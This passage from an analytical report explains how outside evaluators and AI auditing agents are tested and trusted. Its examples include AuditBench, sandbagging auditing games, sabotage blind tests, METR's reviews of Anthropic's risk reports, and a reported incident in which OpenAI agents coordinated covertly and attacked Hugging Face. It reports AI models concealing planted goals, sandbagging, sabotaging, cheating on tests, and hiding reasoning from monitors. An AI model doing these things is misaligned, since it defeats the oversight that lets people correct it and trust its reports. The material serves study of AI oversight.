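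Some researchers answer the objection by showing that a judge agrees with people more than people agree with each other. *FinTrace* (2026) reports agreement of 0.72 between a judge and the human consensus on the quality of final answers, and 0.57 among the humans. This comparison favours the judge, because a consensus is more reliable than the individuals behind it. Suppose that three annotators and a judge are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, with independent errors. Two annotators agree with each other 68% of the time, while the judge agrees with the majority of the three 74% of the time, even though it is no more accurate than any of them. A fair test would compare the judge with one annotator at a time, measuring both against the consensus of the other annotators.

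Experts' labelling errors can make a judge's score too low or too high. Random slips make a judge look worse than it is, since even a perfect judge would agree only 90% of the time with labels that are 90% right. If the experts share a misconception, any judge that also holds it will look better than it is, and neither kappa nor a second round of labelling by similar experts would reveal this.

Before evaluating any AI judge, the team should have at least two experts label each answer independently and calculate their agreement on each criterion. If agreement is low, the experts can discuss the answers they disagreed on and rewrite the criterion. If agreement stays low, the question may have no settled answer, and the team should report how far the experts differ. Replacing the experts with an AI judge would make the grades consistent but hide this disagreement.

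### The international network's guidance

Governments have begun to write down some of this procedure. The Australian Government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, released on 24 July 2026, is meant for outside evaluators and for organisations that assess AI models for governments and businesses. Its text is the *Best Practice* of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, until recently called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network links Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

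Its central advice on judges, which matches the research, is to validate a judge's output against human judgements on a representative sample. It also recommends detailed scoring guides, checks for bias in the judge, and records of the judge's work as well as the model's. It suggests that evaluators consider several judges, calculate how far they agree, and use statistical corrections that combine a few human labels with many automatic grades. Evaluators should decide deliberately whether to automate the grading, because automation can push them towards measuring what is easy to score rather than what they wanted to measure.

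The advice sets no minimum number of labels and no level of agreement that a judge must reach. This is defensible because the same kappa can mean different things in different samples, but it gives an overseer few requirements to hold an evaluator to. An evaluator could label 50 answers, report 96% agreement and truthfully say it had followed the advice.

A representative sample is unsuitable for measuring how well a judge finds rare harm. If 0.5% of answers are harmful, a representative sample of 400 contains about two of them. The harmless answers are enough to estimate the judge's false alarm rate, but two harmful ones are far too few to estimate its detection rate. Anthropic's wellbeing guidance is more useful here because it recommends that an evaluation include cases of different severity, report results for each level, and measure excessive refusals as well as harmful answers.

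The network's guidance mainly covers tests of what a model can do. It excludes tests of how a model tends to behave, tests of AI agents on long tasks and attempts to break a model's safeguards, and it does not cover how to interpret results. It therefore does not address the head of safety's questions about long unsupervised work and concealed misbehaviour. It only partly addresses the question about biological weapons, because it also excludes studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a task.

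## Testing AI auditors on models with planted faults

Experts can't label a sample for the head of safety's question about concealed misbehaviour, because nobody knows which models have a hidden fault. Researchers therefore plant faults in models and count how often auditors find them without being told the answer. Risk analysts have long tested human experts in much the same way.

### Cooke's classical model

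Roger Cooke's 1991 "classical model" scores experts on questions with known answers and uses the scores to weight their opinions on other questions. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, explain that experts are otherwise hard to check because people turn to them when there are no other data to compare their answers with. The analyst therefore also asks calibration questions, which come from the experts' own field and have true values that the analyst knows or will learn later. Cooke and Goossens, in *TU Delft Expert Judgment Data Base*, review 45 expert panels that worked for outside clients, nearly all of which used such questions.

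For each unknown quantity, an expert gives three values: one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. These values mark off four bands, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. The calibration score measures how close the expert comes to that. If pᵢ is the share of true answers that should fall in band i, sᵢ is the share that does, and N is the number of calibration questions:

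D = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ ÷ pᵢ)

calibration score = chance that a chi-squared variable with 3 degrees of freedom is at least 2ND

*Expert elicitation procedure* (Aspinall, 2013) describes this as a test of the hypothesis that the expert is well calibrated. The score is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by bad luck.

A well-calibrated expert can still be useless if the ranges are so wide that they rule out almost nothing. The information score rewards narrower ranges. If band i covers a share rᵢ of all the plausible values, the score for one question is:

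information score = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ ÷ rᵢ)

The analyst averages this over the questions and multiplies it by the calibration score to get the expert's weight. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off may get zero weight.

Suppose two experts answer 20 calibration questions about quantities between 0 and 100. To keep the arithmetic simple, each expert gives the same three values for every question.

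| | Cautious expert | Bold expert |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, 50% and 95% values | 20, 50, 80 | 40, 50, 60 |
| True answers in each band (ideal: 1, 9, 9, 1) | 1, 10, 8, 1 | 4, 6, 6, 4 |
| Calibration score | 0.97 | 0.006 |
| Information score | 0.23 | 1.15 |
| Share of the weight | 97% | 3% |

The bold expert is five times as informative but gets almost no weight, because eight true answers fell outside the expert's ranges when only two should have. Informativeness affects weight more when the experts being compared are both well calibrated. A third expert with the same calibration as the cautious expert but ranges half as wide would get 3.5 times the cautious expert's weight.

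Real experts can be more overconfident than the bold expert. In a reliability assessment for the Australian Department of Defence, the ranges experts gave with 90% confidence contained the true value only 36% of the time on average.

Weights will look good on the questions that set them, so out-of-sample checks set the weights on 80% of the calibration questions and score the weighted panel on the rest. In these checks, performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies from after 2006, which would happen by chance about one time in a thousand. A more lasting objection to the method is the effort it takes. Hanea and Nane call it "fairly demanding" in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, and in the Defence assessment an equal-weighted average and a round of discussion already improved the experts' judgements a good deal.

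These checks show that skill carries over from some calibration questions to others, but they can't show that it carries over to the target questions, because nobody knows the answers to those. Tests with planted faults have the same problem, since they can't show that an auditor's skill carries over to faults nobody knows about.

### A model with a hidden goal

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams of researchers to find it. The goal was to do whatever is rated highly by reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The model could describe this goal but had learned not to. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

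Four attempts are too few to give a useful detection rate, since three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The researchers couldn't keep repeating the game, because each run needs a team that doesn't know the answer and there are too few expert auditors to keep recruiting new teams.

AI agents don't have this problem, because each run can start without any memory of the last. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) describes three agents, including an investigator that could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its internal workings. The investigator found the hidden goal in 13% of single investigations, and it often failed because it fixated on an early idea. When the researchers ran many investigations in parallel and had another agent combine the findings, the rate rose to 42%.

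Four independent investigations, each with a 13% chance of success, would have a 43% chance of at least one success. Running many investigations therefore seems to have helped less than it would have if they were independent. The investigations may have followed the same wrong ideas, or the combining step may have dropped some right answers. An overseer who hears that 50 agents examined a model shouldn't treat them as 50 independent auditors.

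A second agent built tests for a fault that a researcher had named, and 88% of its tests distinguished models with the fault from models without it. Most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare faults. The third agent held hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything worrying, and produced many suspicious transcripts for a person to read. It found seven of ten planted faults this way.

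All these figures come from the company that built the agents. The 13% and 42% may also be too high, because the team had only one hidden-goal model and used it both to improve the investigator and to test it.

### Detection rates for 14 faults

*AuditBench* provides many more models, covering 14 faults that include flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret preference for Russia's interests. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each fault into Meta's Llama 3.3 70B using either conversations that demonstrated the fault or 40,000 invented documents that described it. Many of the resulting models confessed when asked, so the researchers also trained them to conceal the fault. One method trained them on answers with the confessions edited out, and a stricter one also penalised confessions. The two ways to plant each fault and two ways to conceal it produced 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues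 report that the document-trained models confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts before this extra training and about 2% after the stricter version.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools and ended each run with ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess described the planted fault.

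The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the target model. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0%. With this tool, a helper model writes up to 100 varied openings, the target model continues each one as plain text instead of as a chat reply, and the agent reads the results. Tools that look inside the model did worse than the best tools of this sort. One that pushed the model's internal activity towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3%, because the model started reporting faults it didn't have and the agent investigated them.

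The averages hide very large differences between faults. This table gives the success rates for three of them.

| Planted fault | Runs with each set of tools | Chat only | With an extra tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholds information if animals might come to harm | 64 | 94% | 58%, with transcripts from an automated tester |
| Agrees with users who are wrong | 64 | 27% | 64%, with the same transcripts |
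| Opposes AI regulation (document-trained, milder concealment) | 16 | 6% | 94%, with the plain-text tool |

The automated tester was Petri, an open-source Anthropic tool that puts a model through many invented scenarios. It made the agent better at finding one fault and worse at finding another. Agents that had Petri's summaries questioned the model directly only about a third as often, and many of their questions were about ideas from the summaries.

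An overseer can use such a table to see which faults an agent is likely to find. If the chat-only agent reports nothing, she has some reason to believe that the model doesn't withhold information to protect animals, but little reason to believe that it doesn't give in to mistaken users. The rates apply to the agent and its tools in combination. An agent can fail to use good evidence that a tool produces, and in two-thirds of the runs that offered an unassisted version of the plain-text tool, the agent never used the tool at all. An overseer should therefore ask for results from the exact combination that examined her model.

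The agent's success also depended on how the researchers planted and concealed a fault. Averaged over the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document-trained models with the milder concealment training, and in 22.2% on demonstration-trained models with the stricter training. The plain-text tool found over 80% of faults in document-trained models but averaged 58.0% overall, so it must have found only about 31% in the other models. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two points. An overseer rarely knows which group her model resembles, so it is safer for her to assume the 31% rate than the overall average.

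Some of these percentages also come from 64 runs on only four models. The runs give a fairly precise estimate of how often the agent finds that fault in those four, but much weaker evidence of how often it would find it in another model.

Newer tools have raised the average a little. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that makes a model describe what it has learned from later training. An agent with the add-on succeeded in 59% of *AuditBench* runs, against 53% for the next-best tool in their comparison. That is only about one point above the 58.0% that Sheshadri and colleagues now report for the plain-text tool. A rebuilt version of the hidden-goal model revealed 16 of 52 planted behaviours with the add-on and two without it, but even with the add-on it never stated the goal that connected them.

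### Tests that include sound models

*AuditBench* has no sound models, and its agent always makes ten guesses, so it gives detection rates without the false alarm rates that an overseer also needs. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, show how much false alarm rates can matter. A model sandbags when it conceals its real ability during tests. One team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, prepared two sandbagging models and three sound ones. The team gave the sound models odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

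The human auditors had 160 working hours to examine the five models and judged only one correctly. They caught one sandbagger, missed the other and flagged all three sound models. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they got two of the five right, the same score they would have had by calling every model a sandbagger. This second attempt would have looked like a success in a game that counted only the faults found.

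Shenoy and colleagues later tested their add-on with the two sandbagging models. 33.0% of its answers contained a claim of some kind of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% for *AuditBench* models that didn't sandbag. An answer is therefore about twice as likely to contain such a claim when the model sandbags, so a single claim is useful evidence but far from proof.

Anthropic has run a similar blind test on the audit it uses before releasing its models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two harmless versions. An AI auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in the real audits, then had two hours to judge the models from the results.

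Bowman identified all five correctly. The AI auditor's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had recorded clear sabotage by the other two and nearly always flagged it in its notes on individual transcripts, but it left this out when it condensed thousands of transcripts into one report. Bowman found the evidence by opening the transcripts with the highest scores for worrying or bizarre behaviour.

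Anthropic already relies on such audits. It used its agents to help assess Claude Opus 4 and included some of their findings in that model's system card, the document a company publishes about a model's abilities and risks. Its later report on the risk of sabotage cites the audits of Claude Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 as evidence that the risk is low. The blind test supports using audits as evidence about open sabotage. But the three saboteur models were not trained to hide from an audit, and Treutlein and colleagues expect a model whose sabotage looks like honest mistakes to be much harder to catch.

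### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

These rates are all for planted faults. If natural faults are harder to find, auditors will find them less often, and an overseer who relies on these rates will be too easily reassured.

Researchers usually plant a fault with a short burst of narrow training, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training changes a small and readable part of the model. A fault that develops gradually throughout training may not produce such a change. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks (2025) lists similar weaknesses in his own hidden-goal model. Its training data included documents that more or less stated the goal, so an auditor who found one had most of the answer. The training had also made the model odd in ways unrelated to the goal.

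Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on Marks's post, wrote that provoking current models in conversation works well because they are bad at keeping secrets consistently. He doesn't expect it to work on the future systems that concern him most. Another commenter wrote that even an auditor that found every planted fault wouldn't convince them that a new model was safe, because a model that works against its auditors will exploit whatever they can't see.

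But planted faults can also be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues point out that their sandbagging models had learned to underperform directly, without reasoning about it. A model that sandbags as part of a plan might write the plan down where an auditor could read it. It might also resist the auditor more cleverly, so it could be easier or harder to catch. The rate at which auditors find planted faults therefore isn't a reliable upper or lower limit on the rate for natural ones.

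Marks accepts much of the objection. He thinks that if the field tests only on artificial cases, it runs a huge risk of developing methods that work only on those cases. He defends planted faults because they are the only ones researchers can show an auditor has missed. With natural faults, researchers can check whether what the auditor reports is real, but they have no complete list to compare it with. He suggests also testing auditors on natural faults that were discovered after a model's release, such as the flattery in a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew.

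Testing auditors on faults that nobody planted would help, but the known ones are a biased sample too. Somebody has already noticed them, so they are probably easier to find than faults nobody has noticed yet. An AI auditor may also have read about a famous fault in its training data, and Marks says that an audit is usually trivial for someone who knows roughly what to look for.

Sheshadri and colleagues respond by varying the training methods, because nobody knows which one produces faults most like those of a future model. This seems to be the best reply available, since a tool that works on all four kinds of *AuditBench* model is more likely to work on a fifth kind than one that works only on document-trained models. So far, the best tools do not work on all four kinds.

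Researchers also disagree about whether to try to improve these scores at all. Richard Ngo argued in the comments that bad measures are worse than none, because they draw researchers away from understanding the problem. Marks agreed about bad measures but thought this one could become good. Fabien Roger thought most of the value lay in building better faulty models, and expected any given method to find a given fault either almost always or almost never. The rise from 6% to 94% for opposition to AI regulation fits his view. Marks estimated that building the hidden-goal model took 8 to 12 months of one person's time, and that a similar one would now take 1.5 to 3 months.

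A poor result on planted faults is more useful to an overseer than a good one. If an auditor finds only 22% of the faults in one group of artificial models, that result gives her no reason to trust it when it reports no faults in a real model. She can put some trust in an auditor that finds 90% when it checks for faults of that kind, but less when faults arise or are hidden in other ways.

### What to check in an AI auditor's report

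Before the head of safety relies on the AI auditor's list of suspected faults, she should ask for the auditor's detection and false alarm rates on each kind of fault, measured with the tools it used in this audit. If nobody has measured those rates for concealed misbehaviour, the fact that the list includes none is very weak evidence that the model has none.

Someone should then read transcripts as well as the summary, because the summary left out two of the three saboteurs. Reading all 2,100 transcripts at a minute each would take 35 hours, so the reader has to start with the highest-scoring ones, including those marked as merely bizarre. Reading a random handful of the low-scoring ones could also reveal problems that the auditor's scoring missed.

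Average scores need a suitable comparison. In Anthropic's blind test, even the two harmless versions scored worse than the commercial Claude model, because their extra training had made them erratic. Comparing them with that model would therefore have flagged both harmless versions as well as all three sabotaging ones.

Anyone reading an audit should also check what the auditor tried, because it can't clear a model on a subject it never raised. Some auditors refuse to play a malicious user or play one badly. *ANCHOR* (2026), which proposes an auditor that will play one, argues that this makes models look safer than they are. Someone should also try to reproduce each reported fault in a fresh conversation. A model's confession isn't enough, because some models have admitted to faults they didn't have.

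A model may behave well because it can tell it is being tested. Anthropic has developed a measure of how easy it is to tell Petri's conversations from real use, and an overseer can ask for that figure. If the test conversations are easy to recognise, good behaviour in them is weaker evidence. The company's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes evaluations like Petri as "only proxies for real-world misalignment".

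A report's overall conclusion can be wrong even if each finding in it is right. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that this can happen when people combine results without accounting for correlated errors. Whoever signs the overall conclusion needs to know which results could be wrong for the same reason.

An overseer can test an auditor most directly by adding two unmarked models to its normal queue, one with a known fault and one that is sound. These models serve as calibration questions alongside the real audit, like the ones experts answer in Cooke's method. If the auditor misses the planted fault, the overseer learns this before acting on its report about the real model.

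## METR: one evaluator and the limits it states

An overseer can test an auditor who works for her by slipping a faulty model into the queue, but she can rarely do that to an outside evaluator, so she usually has to judge it by what it publishes. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, publishes a good deal about the conclusions its work can't support. It mainly studies what AI systems can do without supervision and how much they speed up AI research. Biological weapons are outside that field, so METR can help with at most two of the head of safety's three questions.

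METR began as ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center, and became a separate organisation in December 2023. Before then, it tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude, and some people took these tests for audits. In 2024 METR said it had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or was providing "meaningful oversight or accountability".

OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 named ARC as an outside group with early access, and ARC tested for dangerous abilities, so the tests were easy to mistake for an audit. METR called them informal pilots or research collaborations. Under its confidentiality agreements it had no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody formally expected its findings to affect the release. It could not train GPT-4 further to bring out hidden abilities, and it never had the final version, which OpenAI had improved in relevant ways. OpenAI wrote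 that ARC would need to train the model further and test the final version before anyone could make a reliable judgement, so ARC's testing did not mean that GPT-4 had been cleared.

### How long a task a model can complete

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. It gives the model software tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to the model's success rate, which falls as the tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

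A model's 50% horizon is a poor guide to how long a job one can safely hand over to it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. If its success rate followed the usual S-shaped (logistic) curve, these figures imply a 95% horizon of about two minutes.

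The method also needs tasks that the model fails. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks in the set, there is little data to show where its success rate drops, so the estimate is very uncertain. METR wrote in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The head of safety wants to know whether her model can work for days at a time. METR can use its tasks to show that a weaker model can't, but not to determine whether the strongest models can.

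In June 2026 METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic software. In some runs it exploited bugs in the test environment, and in others it used methods that weren't allowed. The model's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted those runs.

| How METR counted runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
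|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. The interval is so wide because excluding the cheating left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

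The 11.3-hour figure, which comes from the standard method, is a reasonable estimate of how long a task the model will complete within the rules. It may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to complete it honestly. The 270-hour figure probably overstates that ability, because a model that uses a shortcut on a task that takes a person 20 hours has not done 20 hours of work.

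METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research, and that it would not allow fully automated AI research. METR based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. The conclusion may well be right, but it is an informed opinion that depends partly on the developer's own figures, so an overseer should give it less weight than a successful measurement.

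OpenAI's monitoring had caught the model cheating and concealing misbehaviour, and OpenAI had told METR about it. This somewhat reassured METR, which took it as a sign that OpenAI would also catch something worse. METR added that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. The evidence that OpenAI's monitoring works is limited, because the faults it caught were fairly overt.

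### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR also reviews reports in which Anthropic argues that its models pose little risk of catastrophe. It grades the reasoning and information behind each claim separately from whether it agrees with the claim.

The first report concerned sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, put the risk from Anthropic's models at "very low, but not fully negligible". METR agreed that the risk was low in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Its reviewers had seen the complete report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and some unpublished test data. They also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, for example that it had not trained the model in a way that would silently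 reduce a dangerous ability. METR could not publish the answers. It wanted to check them by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but managed only one interview before publication.

Anthropic revised parts of its report after a question from METR, a correction that readers of the public version could not have prompted. Models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a company that penalises bad reasoning during training may teach a model to hide it. Anthropic first told METR that there had been negligible pressure of this kind. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible.

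METR's main disagreement was on the same subject. It thought the model could have misaligned habits that never appeared in its written reasoning, though it considered this unlikely. It gave little weight to Anthropic's success in finding planted faults, because those faults were broad and easy to trigger. Anthropic redacted only small parts of its report, and METR judged the redactions justified on balance. Anthropic had the right to review METR's text before publication and made no changes.

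For its March 2026 *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which concerned Claude Opus 4.6, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the report's public version. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions. METR learned from private messages about methodological problems in an experiment on how well the model could carry out a hidden side task. The model was probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported, which was mildly reassuring, but METR now thought it slightly more likely that other experiments contained undetected mistakes.

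Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests, but METR described its own view as "uncertain". METR expected the model to recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial, and it knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. Anthropic's claim is very close to the head of safety's question about concealed misbehaviour, and someone who read only METR's overall conclusion would not have learned that METR was uncertain about it.

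METR agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible. It said its confidence came partly from the weeks Opus 4.6 had already been in public use without a major incident. That record is fair evidence about Opus 4.6, but it is no use to someone deciding whether to release a new model.

In May 2026 METR also reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field. METR found that the section did not adequately support this claim. Its objections to a staff survey that Anthropic cited included the survey's small size, the way Anthropic had framed it, and the counting of one missing answer as a "no". METR also found that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely.

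In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. METR saw some non-public material for the review but had no specific redactions to comment on. The review did not apply to Mythos Preview, a later and more capable Claude model.

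An overseer who recorded only METR's conclusions would write down the same result for all three reviews. But if she plans to accept a similar argument for the next model, she needs to know that METR found the argument for Opus 4.6 inadequate. The conclusion depended on later evidence about Opus 4.6, which won't be available for its successor.

In its next risk report, published in August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR published its review of the report's section on this risk on 20 October. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi says METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

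### The speed of Anthropic's research

On 5 November 2026, METR published its review of the August report's section on automated research, together with a separate study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. Anthropic had set itself a threshold, which it would reach when its AI sped up research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic said in August it did not believe it had reached this threshold. METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. The data included test scores for three unreleased models better than any available to the public.

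METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. On a simple reading, AI alone would account for a speed-up of about 1.8 times, just under the threshold, but the estimate is far too uncertain to show which side Anthropic is on. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the study as her colleagues' work, said Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. Her comment appears in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

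Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises several weaknesses that METR listed in its own estimate. The benchmark scores come from tasks that are easy to grade, so they may exaggerate real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the study and had little confidence in this conclusion. Employees using the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR treated that as very weak evidence, because the employees had answered quickly and a faster employee does not speed up the whole company to the same degree.

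Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, although METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk and to state whether redacted material had mattered to them. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal, in text reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who admitted "We redacted a lot". He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

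The redactions weaken some findings more than others. Outsiders have some basis for believing that progress has sped up, because Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 times in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's corresponding figure rose to 1.9 when it added the unreleased models. The claim that AI caused 80% of the speedup depends much more on trust in METR. Even METR's researchers were very unsure how to interpret the redacted evidence, so another competent team with the same access might have reached a different figure.

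METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to thezvi, which counts in METR's favour because the finding did not simply confirm what the team already believed. It is less clear whether the finding went against Anthropic's interests, because the company was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month, and news of rapid progress might attract investors as well as alarm regulators.

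### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August, had to establish what had happened rather than what a model could do. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

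Good records can establish facts such as how many agents took part and how much they wrote to each other, but the agents' motives are harder to determine. METR thought the agents seemed to have been trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers. But any such conclusion has to rely on what the agents wrote, and METR had warned in 2025 that a model's written reasoning can leave out misaligned motives.

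The agents belonged to OpenAI, so an outside investigator depended heavily on OpenAI for a complete record of what they did. METR lists the investigation as a partnership on its *Featured Research* page. The agents themselves could also have damaged the record. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, published in October, METR urged companies to protect their monitoring tools as critical security equipment, according to its *Updates* page. An overseer would most like to know how often similar agents would do the same thing in other tests, and even a perfect account of one attack would not show that.

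The incident also tests METR's June reassurance about OpenAI's monitoring. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI didn't find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR's reassurance was mainly about the monitoring of models in internal use, and the attack happened during a test, so the delay doesn't refute the reassurance. But anyone keeping a track record for METR should count the delay as some evidence that the reassurance was too generous.

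### Money, access and control over the text

METR accepts no payment from AI companies for assessing risks. It relies on donations, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. However, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI give it free access to their models and free tokens, the units of text they normally charge for. METR uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

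METR probably depends on the companies more for access than for tokens. It could buy a lot of tokens with $71 million, but it can't buy access to an unreleased model or a company's training records. Of the 22 risk assessments it lists, 19 involved a partnership with a company, and the other three concerned models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. If the American companies stopped giving METR access, it would lose most of the evidence that makes its reports worth reading.

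This gives METR a reason to be gentle, but some evidence suggests that it can criticise a company and keep its access. Anthropic gave it access for 11 weeks starting in August, three months after METR found part of the company's February report inadequate. However, in each of its reviews from October 2025 to October 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. That may be because the risk was low. But it means the reviews include no example of METR telling Anthropic that a risk was unacceptably high, so an overseer can't yet know how readily it would do so.

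METR also has other ties to the companies. It hired an economist from OpenAI, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). It advises developers on their safety policies, and in 2023 it publicly backed the type of policy under which Anthropic now writes its risk reports. Someone who helped shape a standard may be very good at spotting where a company falls short of it but slower to notice what the standard leaves out, and refusing payment doesn't remove that kind of shared error.

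Control over what METR may publish has varied by project. The table includes METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR explained in posts collected in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* that the companies decided which private evidence it could disclose but had no editorial control.

| METR's work | What the company could do | What it did |
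|---|---|---|
| Sabotage review, October 2025 | Review the text for confidential information | Made no changes |
| Sabotage review, March 2026 | Veto publication | Had METR reword one minor point |
| Four-company report, May 2026 | Withhold private evidence | Withheld nothing important to the conclusions, apart from stated exceptions |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Block conclusions that relied on private information | Left conclusions and tone unchanged |
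| Speed of Anthropic's research, November 2026 | Redact any private information, but not block overall conclusions about risk | Redacted most of the key evidence |

Evaluators may write more cautiously when they know a company can block publication, even if it never does. Readers see only the final text, so they can't tell whether this happened. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation only for confidential material. But because OpenAI had the legal right to block some conclusions, METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

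In March METR had said it wanted to limit companies to redactions and end their general right of veto. The November terms did that, so readers can be fairly confident that the overall conclusion was METR's own. But they had less evidence to check it against than in the earlier reviews. An overseer who has to choose should usually prefer an evaluator that can state its conclusion freely over one that can show her more evidence, because she can see where evidence is missing but not whether someone quietly softened a conclusion.

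### Whether METR can keep secrets

Companies will share unreleased models and training data only with an evaluator they trust to keep them secure, so METR's security affects what it can find out. METR staff have also worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI, which brings them closer to sensitive systems. On 31 August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key that let them use AI models on METR's account, and later somebody systematically probed METR's internet-facing systems.

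METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information. The stolen key worked only for public models, so its theft suggests careless handling of a credential but not a leak of secrets. METR deserves some credit for publishing the incidents. Still, it might not have noticed an intruder who got further, so a company could reasonably ask for an outside security test before handing over its training records.

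## Which evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI let in, and for which questions

A developer that gives outside evaluators access to its systems also decides what to ask them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) divides external testing into independent evaluations, reviews of methods and probing by subject experts.

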